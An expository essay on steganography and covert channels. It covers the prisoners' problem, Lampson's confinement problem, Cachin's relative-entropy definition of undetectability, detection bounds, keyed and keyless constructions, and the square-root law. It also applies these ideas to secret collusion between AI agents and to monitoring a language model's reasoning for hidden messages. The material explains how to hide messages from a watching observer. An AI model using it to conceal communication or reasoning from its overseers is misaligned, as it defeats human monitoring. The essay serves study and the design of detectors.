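# Covert channels and steganography between agents: Cachin's definition of undetectability and its uses

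## The prisoners' problem and the basic terms

Steganography is the practice of sending a message so that only its intended receiver notices it. The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices, Alice and Bob, sit in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will end the correspondence at any sign of a plot. Alice therefore needs to write a letter that reads like any other but still lets Bob recover the plan.

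In Simmons's version, the warden lets letters through because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on a way to prove who wrote each message. Later writers mostly dropped the forgery but still had the warden read the letters. In Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000), the warden sends both prisoners to a high-security prison if he detects any sign of a hidden message. Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas, in *Defining Security in Steganographic Systems*, consider a system insecure if the warden can even suspect secret communication.

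The warden stands for any observer, a party who reads the public channel and tries to tell which messages hide something. A covertext is a message that hides nothing. A stegotext is a message that Alice sends in place of a covertext and that carries something hidden. A passive observer only reads messages, while an active observer may also alter them. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, retell a First World War case of an active observer, in which a censor changed the cablegram "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased". The reply, "Is Father dead or deceased?", revealed that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

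Alice and Bob usually share a secret key. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a steganographic system as three algorithms. The first generates the key. The second takes the key, the hidden message and the channel's history and produces a stegotext. The third uses the key to recover the message from the stegotext. Everything else about the system may be public. Auguste Kerckhoffs advised cryptographers in 1883 to assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key, and Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn apply this advice to steganography. On their tentative definition, a system is secure if an observer who fully understands it but does not have the key finds no grounds even for suspicion.

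### Encryption, steganography and watermarking

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its existence. Petitcolas and colleagues remark that an encrypted email between a known drug dealer and somebody not yet under suspicion has obvious implications, whether or not the police can read it. A government that cannot read encrypted traffic can still recognise it and block it. Even a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, does not solve this problem. Nobody without the key can tell its output from random bits, but prisoners do not ordinarily send each other random bits, and Cachin observes that no warden would allow it.

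Steganography aims to hide the existence of a message, which is different from hiding its content. The two aims are easy to confuse, and Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas find this confusion in earlier attempts at a definition. Some of these required that the observer learn nothing about the hidden message. That requirement assumes there is a hidden message, but the observer is trying to find out whether there is one.

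In watermarking, the public knows that the mark exists. A film studio may announce that every copy of a film carries a mark of ownership. The difficulty is making a mark that a pirate cannot remove without spoiling the film. Putting a different mark in each copy, so that the studio can trace an illegal copy to the customer who bought it, is called fingerprinting. A watermark may be imperceptible to the eye but still detectable, in which case it fails completely as steganography. This does not matter for watermarking, because a pirate who detects the mark learns nothing new. A stegotext may be undetectable but so fragile that changing one word destroys the hidden message.

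### Covert and subliminal channels

Ten years before the prisoners' problem, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) posed a similar one about computer programs. A customer runs a service program that somebody else wrote and gives it confidential data. The customer can forbid the service to write files or send messages to its owner. But the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the service determines the amount. The service could encode the customer's age in the cents, so that the owner learns from a bill of $80.47 instead of $80.00 that the customer is 47.

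Lampson thought that strict rules about the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Closing it altogether requires the customer to calculate the bill from published prices, while the service keeps the right to refuse the job. Purchase orders in industry work in much the same way. Where closing a channel like this is too burdensome, Lampson's fallback is to limit how much information it can carry.

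A covert channel is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. Lampson used the term more narrowly. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel, since its purpose is to inform the owner, and kept "covert" for things with no such purpose, like the load on the computer. For example, a service can alternate between calculating and reading from disk while another program watches how fast the machine runs. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get the data through reliably if the alternation affects the speed at all. A bill is meant to convey a price, not a customer's age, so Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which extends Lampson's problem to programs that reason strategically, treats the amount of the bill as a covert channel. This wider usage is more convenient because it also covers things like the choice of a move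 in a game.

Simmons came to the subject through arms control. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a procedure that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could carry hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

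Simmons (1985) explains the simplest case in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The host, acting as the warden, holds a key that decrypts every ciphertext, and so can check that it contains exactly the agreed message. But suppose the sender and receiver have two secret encryption keys, and a ciphertext made with either one decrypts to the same message. The sender uses one key for a hidden 0 and the other for a hidden 1. The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds the expected text and passes the ciphertext on. The receiver encrypts that text with both keys, sees which result matches the ciphertext that arrived, and learns the hidden bit.

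In this kind of system, every hidden bit uses up one bit of authentication. Suppose the sender adds sixteen zeros to each 48-bit message as proof of authenticity. A forger who picks a 64-bit ciphertext at random has one chance in 2¹⁶ that it will decrypt to something ending in sixteen zeros. If every message has two valid ciphertexts instead of one, to carry one hidden bit, the forger's chance doubles to one in 2¹⁵.

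Some digital signature schemes have room for a hidden message. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer draws a fresh random number for each signature, and Simmons's sender uses the hidden message in place of that number. A receiver who knows the signing key can recover the message, while everyone else sees only a valid signature. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons called such a channel subliminal because the host can inspect the protocol that contains it but cannot detect the channel. The idea of replacing a random choice with a hidden message recurs throughout the subject.

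### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

Information theory measures how much room a random choice offers. Let X be a random variable that takes the value x with probability P(x). Its entropy, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over all values of x and 0 log 0 counts as 0. Consider a source that emits the letter A with probability 0.6 and the letter B with probability 0.4. Its entropy is

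−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next letter. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a source that always emits A has an entropy of 0. The source above is nearly as unpredictable as the coin. The cents on Lampson's bill have at most a hundred values, so they can carry at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and they carry that much only when all hundred values are equally likely.

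A receiver often cannot observe the thing of interest and has to infer it from something else. The mutual information of X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the idea with rain and umbrellas. To apply their example to the A/B source, let A be a dry day and B a wet one. Someone who consults a perfect forecast carries an umbrella on exactly the wet days, so an observer can infer the weather from the umbrella with certainty, and the mutual information is the full 0.971 bits. If the person instead ignores the weather when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the observer learns nothing about the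 weather from that choice, and the mutual information is 0.

A person who judges by the clouds, and is right four times in five in both wet and dry weather, falls between them. This person carries an umbrella with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the umbrella has an entropy of 0.990 bits. Given the weather, 0.722 bits remain, the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The mutual information is the difference, 0.268 bits. Seeing the umbrella therefore reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about the weather from 0.971 bits to 0.703.

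Bob wants the mutual information between the hidden message and what he receives to be high. The observer's problem calls for another quantity, one that compares two distributions over the same set of messages. The relative entropy of P with respect to Q, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

A term in which P(x) is positive and Q(x) is zero counts as infinite. The logarithm measures how strongly the observation x favours P over Q, and D(P‖Q) is the average of this logarithm when P is the true distribution. Cachin builds a statistical test for hidden messages on D(P‖Q).

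Let P be the A/B source and let Q be a fair coin. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8 = 0.029 bits. This equals 1 bit minus the entropy of the source. For a variable with any finite number of possible values, its entropy and its relative entropy with respect to the uniform distribution add up to the logarithm of that number.

Now let Q emit A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. In one direction,

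D(P‖Q) = 0.6 log₂ (0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂ (0.4/0.1) = −0.351 + 0.800 = 0.449 bits,

and in the other,

D(Q‖P) = 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.4) = 0.526 − 0.200 = 0.326 bits.

Relative entropy is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, though it often helps to think of it as one. For example, if Q emits only A, then D(P‖Q) is infinite, because a single B from the source P rules Q out. But D(Q‖P) is just log₂ (1/0.6) = 0.737 bits, because a long run of As is unlikely under P but possible.

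One property does match ordinary distance: relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The proof is short. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = Q(x)/P(x), multiply both sides by P(x), and add up over all x for which P(x) is positive:

−D(P‖Q) · ln 2 = Σ P(x) ln (Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ 0.

(If Q(x) = 0 for some value x, D is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.) Hence D(P‖Q) ≥ 0. D is zero only if every t equals 1, which means that Q(x) = P(x) for every x. So if the relative entropy between covertext and stegotext is zero, the two have the same distribution, and an observer cannot tell them apart even with unlimited ingenuity and computing power.

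### Agents and their reasons for secrecy

Actions can carry hidden messages, just as letters can. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a chess player or a trading program. The usual mathematical model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. Sokota and colleagues define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state after the agent acts. In the video game Pong, for example, the state includes the positions of the ball and paddles, the actions move a paddle, and the reward comes from winning points. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state, and the agent usually aims for a policy with a high expected total reward. If the policy chooses action A with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.4 in some state, the agent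 behaves like the A/B source there, and its choice has an entropy of 0.971 bits. A policy that always chooses A has an entropy of zero, so someone who knows the policy learns nothing from watching the agent follow it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes agents whose objectives are identical, overlapping or wholly opposed. Agents whose interests only partly overlap, such as rival sellers who would both gain from higher prices, can profit by coordinating where others want them to compete. If the punishment for open collusion outweighs the profit, and hidden collusion goes unpunished, then agents do better by colluding secretly than by colluding openly or competing honestly, as Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*.

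## Cachin's definition: detection as a statistical test

Secret collusion benefits the colluders only while nobody notices it, so both they and the people who oversee them need a measure of how noticeable a hidden message is. No such measure was accepted as of May 1998. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, observed that Shannon had given a theory of secrecy and Simmons a theory of authentication, but that steganography had nothing comparable. Cachin proposed a mathematical definition of security for steganography that same year and revised his paper several times, most recently in 2004.

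An observer who reads Alice's letter must decide whether it is innocent or hides something. This is a hypothesis test, a choice between two explanations of the same data. Cachin's definition uses the relative entropy between the distributions of innocent letters and letters that hide something, because this quantity limits how well any such test can perform.

### The model

When Alice is inactive, she sends a covertext C, a random message with distribution P_C. When she is active, she sends a stegotext S with distribution P_S. She computes S from the hidden message E, a key K that she shares with Bob, and private random choices R. She may alter a covertext or write the stegotext from scratch. Bob uses S and K to form an estimate Ê of the hidden message. Bob, unlike the observer, knows whether Alice is active.

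The observer knows everything except K and R, including P_C, the distribution of E, and the procedures Alice and Bob follow, so she can calculate P_S. The stegotexts for any one key may look quite unlike covertexts. This does not help her detect them as long as the difference disappears in the average over all keys, since she does not know which key Alice is using.

Cachin calls the system ε-secure against passive observers if

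D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if D(P_C‖P_S) = 0. There is also a condition on usefulness. The hidden message must be uncertain beforehand, H(E) > 0, and Bob's estimate must tell him something about it, I(E;Ê) > 0. Otherwise Alice could achieve perfect security by throwing the message away and sending an ordinary covertext. The condition is weak, because a small fraction of a bit is enough to satisfy it.

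If Alice sends several letters that depend on one another and hides something in one of them, Cachin counts her as active throughout and treats all the letters together as S. An observer may therefore look for patterns across all of them.

Under Cachin's definition, whether Alice can be detected depends equally on what she sends with and without a hidden message. In one of Cachin's examples, she is allowed to send Bob a certain digital picture, and she has worked out a set of pictures that look the same to the eye. She sends a random member of this set whether or not she is hiding a message. If she sent the original picture whenever she had nothing to hide, any other member of the set would give her away.

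Outside events also matter. Suppose that it rains on 40 per cent of days and that Alice's innocent letters always report the weather correctly. When she is sending hidden messages, she still mentions rain in 40 per cent of her letters, but the hidden message determines which ones. Her letters taken alone have exactly the usual distribution, but anyone who checks them against the weather will find them wrong 48 per cent of the time. Cachin therefore computes the relative entropy separately for each state of the outside world and averages the results. In this example, the relative entropy is log₂ (1/0.6) = 0.737 bits on a dry day and log₂ (1/0.4) = 1.322 bits on a wet one, and the average over all days is 0.971 bits.

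### False alarms and misses

The observer's test divides all possible messages into those that lead her to accuse Alice and those that don't. A false alarm occurs, with probability α, when she accuses an inactive Alice. A miss occurs, with probability β, when she fails to accuse an active Alice. Cachin, like most statisticians, calls these type I and type II errors, respectively. Blahut's *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory* (1974), a source for Cachin's approach, reverses the labels.

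It is easy to avoid one kind of error alone. An observer who accuses Alice every day never misses, and one who never accuses her raises no false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson theorem identifies the tests that strike the best balance. For each message c, the observer calculates the log-likelihood ratio,

log₂ (P_C(c)/P_S(c)),

and accuses Alice if it falls below some threshold. No other test with as few false alarms has fewer misses. A higher threshold produces more accusations, hence more false alarms and fewer misses.

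Suppose the covertext comes from the previous section's source, which emits A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, while in the stegotext the two letters are equally likely. The log-likelihood ratio is log₂ (0.6/0.5) = 0.263 for A and log₂ (0.4/0.5) = −0.322 for B. With a threshold of zero, the observer accuses Alice on seeing a B, which gives α = 0.4 and β = 0.5. The average ratio over innocent letters is D(P_C‖P_S), which is 0.029 bits here.

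### The bound on detection

Cachin's main theorem turns a bound on relative entropy into a bound on α and β. It rests on the fact that processing data cannot increase the relative entropy between two distributions. Processing a message means replacing it with something calculated from it, so that some messages which used to be distinct may now give the same result. Let G be a group of messages that all give the same result, with total probability P_C(G) under covertext and P_S(G) under stegotext. Within the group, let p(c) = P_C(c)/P_C(G) and q(c) = P_S(c)/P_S(G). Then

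log₂ (P_C(c)/P_S(c)) = log₂ (P_C(G)/P_S(G)) + log₂ (p(c)/q(c)).

Multiply by P_C(c) and add up over the group:

Σ P_C(c) log₂ (P_C(c)/P_S(c)) = P_C(G) log₂ (P_C(G)/P_S(G)) + P_C(G) · D(p‖q).

The last term is never negative, because relative entropy is never negative. The left-hand sides for all the groups add up to D(P_C‖P_S). Without their last terms, the right-hand sides add up to the relative entropy after processing, which is therefore no larger than before. (A group with P_C(G) = 0 contributes nothing. If P_S(G) = 0 but P_C(G) > 0, the relative entropy was infinite to begin with.)

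The observer's test is itself a way of processing messages, with "accuse" and "do not accuse" as its only results. A covertext leads to an accusation with probability α and a stegotext with probability 1 − β. The relative entropy between the verdicts in the two cases is

d(α,β) = α log₂ (α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂ ((1−α)/β),

and so, for every ε-secure system,

d(α,β) ≤ D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε.

This holds for every test, however much computing power the observer has, and even if she uses coin tosses to decide. We can count the coin tosses as part of the message. They add nothing to the relative entropy because they have the same distribution whether or not Alice is active.

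The same argument applies when someone else processes the messages before the observer reads them. Cachin notes that compressing every message after Alice writes it can never make detection easier.

The bound is simplest for an observer who may not raise any false alarms, perhaps because a rule protects innocent prisoners. With α = 0, the first term vanishes and log₂ (1/β) ≤ ε, or

β ≥ 2^(−ε).

If ε = 0.1, this observer misses at least 93.3 per cent of stegotexts. Her chances of detecting one improve if she tolerates some false alarms. The table gives the smallest probability of a miss that the inequality permits.

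| ε (bits) | α = 0 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.402 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00055 |

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, β is at least about 0.83, so the observer detects at most about 17 per cent of stegotexts. She would detect 5 per cent by ignoring the letters and accusing Alice at random one time in twenty.

If ε = 0, then d(α,β) = 0. The verdict must then have the same distribution in both cases, so α = 1 − β. The test does no better than tossing a weighted coin without reading the letter.

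An observer may not be able to do as well as the table suggests. On the A/B source with a fair coin as stegotext, ε is 0.029. For α = 0.05, the bound allows an observer to catch up to 10.6 per cent of stegotexts. But the best available test is to accuse Alice on one in every eight Bs, which catches only 6.25 per cent.

### Constructions

Suppose that Alice and Bob send each other a Bible verse every day, picked at random from a list of 1,024, and that the warden considers this harmless. They number the verses from 0 to 1,023, so that ten binary digits identify each verse. To hide a ten-bit message, Alice takes a random ten-bit key that she shares with Bob, flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, and sends the verse with the resulting number. Bob looks up the verse's number and flips the same bits back. For any given message, each of the 1,024 keys leads to a different verse,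 so every verse is equally likely. The stegotext therefore has the same distribution as the covertext, and D(P_C‖P_S) = 0.

This scheme is mathematically identical to the one-time pad. In Cachin's version, the covertext is a uniformly random string of n bits and the stegotext is S = E ⊕ K, where E is the message, K is the secret key, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. A warden who would never let a prisoner send random bits may, however, allow random verses.

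The scheme is secure only if Alice's innocent choice really is uniform. Suppose that 128 of the 1,024 verses come from the Psalms, and that Alice, when she has nothing to hide, picks a psalm half the time. Under the scheme she would pick one only an eighth of the time. Even if she has no other preferences, the relative entropy is

0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.125) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.875) = 0.596 bits,

and an observer may grow suspicious when the psalms become rare.

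Anderson and Petitcolas assumed that hiding random-looking material in a covertext adds its entropy to the covertext's, so that H(S) = H(C) + H(E). They suggested either hiding very little or first removing some of the covertext's entropy to make room. In the Bible scheme, the entropy stays at exactly ten bits because the message replaces Alice's random choice. Simmons's channel inside digital signatures also puts the message in place of a random choice.

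Few real covertexts are uniformly distributed. For those that aren't, Cachin describes a scheme that hides one bit. Alice and Bob divide the possible covertexts into two parts, C₀ and C₁, with probabilities as nearly equal as possible. They share one fair key bit K. To hide the bit e, Alice picks a covertext at random from C₀ if e ⊕ K = 0 and from C₁ if e ⊕ K = 1, keeping the relative probabilities of the covertexts within that part unchanged. Bob sees which part the message belongs to and uses K to recover e.

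Let δ be the probability of C₀ minus the probability of C₁. An innocent message falls in C₀ with probability (1+δ)/2 and in C₁ with probability (1−δ)/2, but the random key makes the two parts equally likely for a stegotext. Hence P_S(c) = P_C(c)/(1+δ) for messages in C₀ and P_S(c) = P_C(c)/(1−δ) for messages in C₁, which gives

D(P_C‖P_S) = ((1+δ)/2) log₂ (1+δ) + ((1−δ)/2) log₂ (1−δ).

Since log₂ (1+x) ≤ x/ln 2,

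D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ((1+δ)δ − (1−δ)δ)/(2 ln 2) = δ²/ln 2.

On the A/B source, C₀ contains only A and C₁ only B, so δ = 0.2. Alice sends A and B equally often, and Bob receives one full bit with every letter. The relative entropy is again about 0.029 bits, half the bound of 0.058. The innocent source has an entropy of only 0.971 bits per letter, and a perfectly secure stegotext would have the same entropy, so a single letter could not carry a full bit. The relative entropy equals the difference between the one bit Alice sends per letter and the entropy of the source.

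Alice can become much harder to detect by spreading each hidden bit over several letters. Anderson and Petitcolas suggest hiding it in the parity of a count, meaning whether the count is odd or even. In a pair of letters from the A/B source, the number of As is even with probability 0.52 and odd with probability 0.48. If Alice and Bob divide the pairs this way, δ falls to 0.04 and the relative entropy to about 0.0012 bits. With groups of three letters, δ is 0.008 and the relative entropy is about 0.00005 bits. However, this lowers the rate to one hidden bit for every two or three letters.

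### A secret message that everyone can detect

Cachin uses another parity scheme to show that a perfectly secret message can still be detected with certainty. The covertext is a random string of m bits that always contains an even number of 1s. Alice encrypts a one-bit message with a one-bit key and replaces the first bit with the result. She then sets the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. For example, if the covertext is 10110010 and the encrypted bit is 1, the first bit stays the same and Alice changes the last bit to get 10110011.

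An observer who counts the 1s detects every stegotext and never raises a false alarm, because every covertext has an even number of 1s and every stegotext has an odd number. The relative entropy is therefore infinite, even though the stegotext differs from the covertext in only one of its m bits. The observer still learns nothing about the message, because the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Alice wants to say.

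The example is evidence against two rival definitions from the late 1990s. Zöllner and colleagues required that the stegotext reveal nothing about the hidden message, and Mittelholzer also required that the stegotext stay close to the covertext. The scheme meets both requirements for large m. Alice can repair it by setting the last bit so that the number of 1s is even. Every such string is then equally likely, which makes the scheme perfectly secure.

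An infinite relative entropy does not always mean certain detection. If the covertext is a fair coin flip between A and B, and an active Alice always sends A, then D(P_C‖P_S) is infinite, but a single A does not prove that she is active, since an inactive Alice sends A half the time. If instead an inactive Alice always sends A and an active Alice sends B one time in ten, D(P_C‖P_S) is only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, but a B proves that she is active.

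The order of the two distributions therefore matters, but later papers differ on it. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) keeps Cachin's order, while *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) attributes the reverse, D(P_S‖P_C), to Cachin. Perfect security is the same in either order. For imperfect systems, the reversed quantity gives a different bound: an observer who never misses a stegotext must raise false alarms with probability at least 2^(−ε). If the reversed quantity is finite, every possible stegotext could also occur as a covertext, so no letter can prove Alice guilty. The reversed order would therefore matter more to Alice if the warden punished only on proof.

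### What the key is for

Secrecy does not guarantee undetectability, but the converse seems more plausible. *Perfectly secure steganography* (2015), which proposes hiding messages in the quantum noise of photographs, argues that perfect undetectability implies perfect secrecy, because an observer who could extract the message without the key would know that it existed. By this argument, perfect steganography needs a key at least as long as perfect encryption does.

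However, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) describes perfectly secure systems that have no key. In the simplest one, Alice takes letters from an innocent source two at a time. If the letters match, she sends them unchanged. If they differ, she sends them in alphabetical order to hide a 0 and in reverse order to hide a 1. On the A/B source, the pairs AB and BA each have probability 0.24, and they keep this probability if the hidden bits are fair and independent. The observer can decode the letters just as Bob does, but innocent letters also decode to random bits, so she cannot tell whether she has found a message.

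The 2015 argument leaves out the possibility that an observer can extract a string of bits without recognising it as a message. But Ryabko and Ryabko's system works only if the hidden message already looks like random noise, which they assume. Alice can ensure this by encrypting the message first, which requires a key. If she skips this step and her message is a long row of zeros, she will never send BA, and the observer will soon notice that it is missing.

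Compression might seem to make even this key unnecessary. Suppose Alice's message is "tonight" half the time, and "tomorrow" and "Sunday" a quarter of the time each. If she encodes these as 0, 10 and 11, a series of independent messages becomes fair random bits. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a device that compresses recordings perfectly. Run backwards, the device would turn any random string into a plausible recording. They conclude that with efficient compression, hiding information is usually "either trivial or impossible". Alice could therefore compress her messages into random bits and expand those bits into a recording without a key.

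This works only if Alice's messages have the frequencies for which she designed the code. If she writes "tonight" every time, the compressed message is all zeros, and she sends the same recording over and over. A steganographic system has to work for every distribution of messages, and a system without a key cannot do this and be perfectly secure. To see why, consider a single hidden bit, and let Q₀ and Q₁ be the distributions of the stegotext when the bit is 0 and when it is 1. If Alice hides a 1 with probability p, then

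P_S = (1−p) Q₀ + p Q₁.

This equals P_C for every value of p only if Q₀ = Q₁ = P_C. The stegotext on its own then carries no information about the hidden bit, and Bob has no other information from which to recover it.

A key removes the difficulty, because Q₀ and Q₁ are then averages over all keys. These averages can be equal even though Bob, who knows the key, can tell a hidden 0 from a hidden 1. In the Bible scheme, every message leads to every verse equally often, but for a given key each verse stands for exactly one message. So if perfect security must hold for every distribution of messages, the conclusion of *Perfectly secure steganography* is correct after all. The stegotext is independent of the message, which is Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy, and error-free decoding requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message.

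Alice and Bob also need fresh key bits for each message. Suppose they use the same key bit twice in the partition scheme on the A/B source, and Alice hides the same message bit both times. Both letters then come from the same part, so she sends AA or BB and never AB or BA. Innocent pairs are mixed 48 per cent of the time, so the pair looks more suspicious than before, even though each letter alone does not.

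### Knowing what is normal

All these results depend on the covertext distribution P_C. Cachin calls the model's accuracy for real data the crucial issue and concedes that a fixed covertext distribution seems somewhat unrealistic in practice. One alternative would be to study what people can perceive, since most pictures, texts and sounds are meant for people. Cachin prefers a formal model because it allows proofs about security.

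For some kinds of covertext, even collecting suitable samples is difficult. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, consider the reasoning a language model writes before answering a question. To check whether this reasoning hides anything, an overseer would need samples of innocent reasoning for comparison, but collecting them requires already being able to tell which samples are innocent. Samples from another model may not help, because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. Anwar and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with covertext and ask whether a text helps a reader who can decode it more than one who cannot.

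## Long exchanges, unknown distributions and limited observers

An ε-secure system's guarantee covers a single use, and every further message weakens it. Suppose Alice's letters are independent of one another, whether or not she is hiding anything. The probability of a sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its letters, so the log-likelihood ratio of n letters is the sum of their individual log-likelihood ratios, and the total relative entropy is n · D(P_C‖P_S).

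For the one-bit scheme on the A/B source, the relative entropy between covertext and stegotext is 0.029 bits per letter. For a single letter, an observer who raises no false alarms must miss at least 98 per cent of stegotexts. After 100 letters the total is 2.9 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to 2^(−2.9), or about 13 per cent.

An observer can detect stegotext by counting As. A hundred innocent letters contain 60 As on average, while a hundred stegotext letters contain 50. If the observer accuses Alice when there are fewer than 55 As, the false alarm rate is about 13 per cent and the miss rate is about 18 per cent. With 1,000 letters and a threshold of 550, both error rates are below one in a thousand.

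### Average security

Cachin has a second definition for sources that go on emitting letters indefinitely. Let Cⁿ and Sⁿ be sequences of n covertext and stegotext letters. A system is ε-secure on average if

(1/n) · D(P_Cⁿ‖P_Sⁿ)

tends to a limit of at most ε as n grows, and perfectly secure on average if the limit is zero.

The average relative entropy per letter, D, determines how fast detection improves. For independent letters and a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test has a probability of roughly 2^(−nD) of missing the hidden message after n letters. If the average is zero, the probability of a miss does not fall exponentially, but it may still fall to zero more slowly.

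Suppose Alice uses the one-bit scheme for the first √n letters and then sends innocent ones. If n is a million, she hides 1,000 bits, the total relative entropy is 29 bits, and the average is 0.000029 bits per letter. If n is a hundred million, the total rises to 290 bits while the average falls to 0.0000029. This system is perfectly secure on average, but an observer who counts the As among only the first √n letters will make almost no errors. For this reason, Wang and Moulin (2008) object that Cachin's use of the word "perfect" is misleading here, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography: Capacity, Error Exponents, and Code Constructions*.

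### The square-root law

The observer in this example knows where to look. Alice does much better if she scatters the replaced letters at random over the whole sequence and only the key reveals their positions. Suppose she replaces m of the n letters with fair coin flips, each of which carries one encrypted bit. A letter is then A with probability 0.6 − 0.1m/n. When m/n is small, the relative entropy per letter is about

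(0.1m/n)² / (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × ln 2) = 0.030 m²/n²,

which makes a total of 0.030 m²/n. With m = √n, the total stays at 0.03 bits however long the sequence is.

If Alice accepts a total relative entropy of 0.1 bits, she can replace about 1.8√n letters. She can then hide 182 bits in 10,000 letters and 1,824 in a million, so a hundred times as much covertext holds only ten times as much hidden text. This is because replacing m letters lowers the expected number of As by 0.1m, while the number of As in innocent sequences varies by chance on the scale of √n. Alice's changes are safe only while they are small compared with this variation.

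Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, proves the general result, known as the square-root law of steganographic capacity. If the number of changes grows faster than √n, an observer can make both of her error rates as small as she likes. If it grows more slowly, the total relative entropy tends to zero. If it grows in proportion to √n, the total remains below a constant. Alice can hide slightly more bits than the number of changes, of order √n log n, if she also encodes information in her choice of which letters to change.

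Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers*, prove the law for covertexts that form a stationary Markov chain, in which each letter's probabilities depend only on the letter before it and do not change over time. In Filler's version of the proof, every letter must be able to follow every other. Alice must change each letter independently of her other changes, and her changes must disturb the distribution. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, adds that the key must grow at least in proportion to the message. With a shorter key there are too few possible sets of positions, and an accurate detector exists even when m is small.

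Real images follow the law quite closely. In *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three steganographic methods in practical use. In a result for JPEG images that Filler reprints, the largest message that kept a detector's error rate at a fixed level grew as the image size to the power 0.532 for an error rate of 10 per cent, and 0.535 for 25 per cent. The law predicts an exponent of 0.5. A message filling a given fraction of an image is therefore easier to detect in a large image than in a small one.

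Requiring Alice to change letters independently rules out some much better methods. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", since in other models of steganography the hidden message can grow in proportion to the covertext. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), the law can fail because Alice can write the covertext herself.

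In the parity scheme, Alice draws groups of five letters from the A/B source until the parity of the number of As in a group matches the next hidden bit, then sends that group. A million letters make 200,000 groups and carry 200,000 hidden bits, with a total relative entropy of 0.015 bits. The total grows with the number of groups, but each extra letter per group divides the relative entropy per group by 25. Alice needs only a supply of independent letters and does not have to know that A has a probability of 0.6.

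### Covertext with an unknown distribution

Cachin describes a universal system, which works without knowing the covertext distribution, provided the letters are drawn independently from the same distribution. Alice takes an innocent sequence and compresses it into a code word. She replaces the code word with an encrypted message of the same length, decompresses that message, and sends the resulting sequence. Bob compresses this sequence to recover the encrypted message.

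A suitable code assigns a number to every sequence of n letters whose observed frequencies have an entropy of at most ρ bits per letter. There are roughly 2^(nρ) such sequences. If ρ is slightly above the entropy H of the source, almost every innocent sequence has a number, and Alice sends the rare exceptions unchanged. The stegotexts are uniformly distributed over the numbered sequences, which gives an average relative entropy of about ρ − H. By Cachin's Theorem 4, the system is therefore ε-secure on average for any ε > 0 if the sequence is long enough.

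Average security is again a weak guarantee. Suppose Alice chooses ρ = 0.98 for the A/B source, which has an entropy of 0.971. The average is about 0.009 bits per letter, so the total for 10,000 letters is about 90 bits. The code is equally likely to produce a sequence with 58 per cent As or one with 58 per cent Bs, since both have an entropy of 0.98. About half of Alice's stegotexts will therefore contain more Bs than As, which practically never happens in 10,000 innocent letters.

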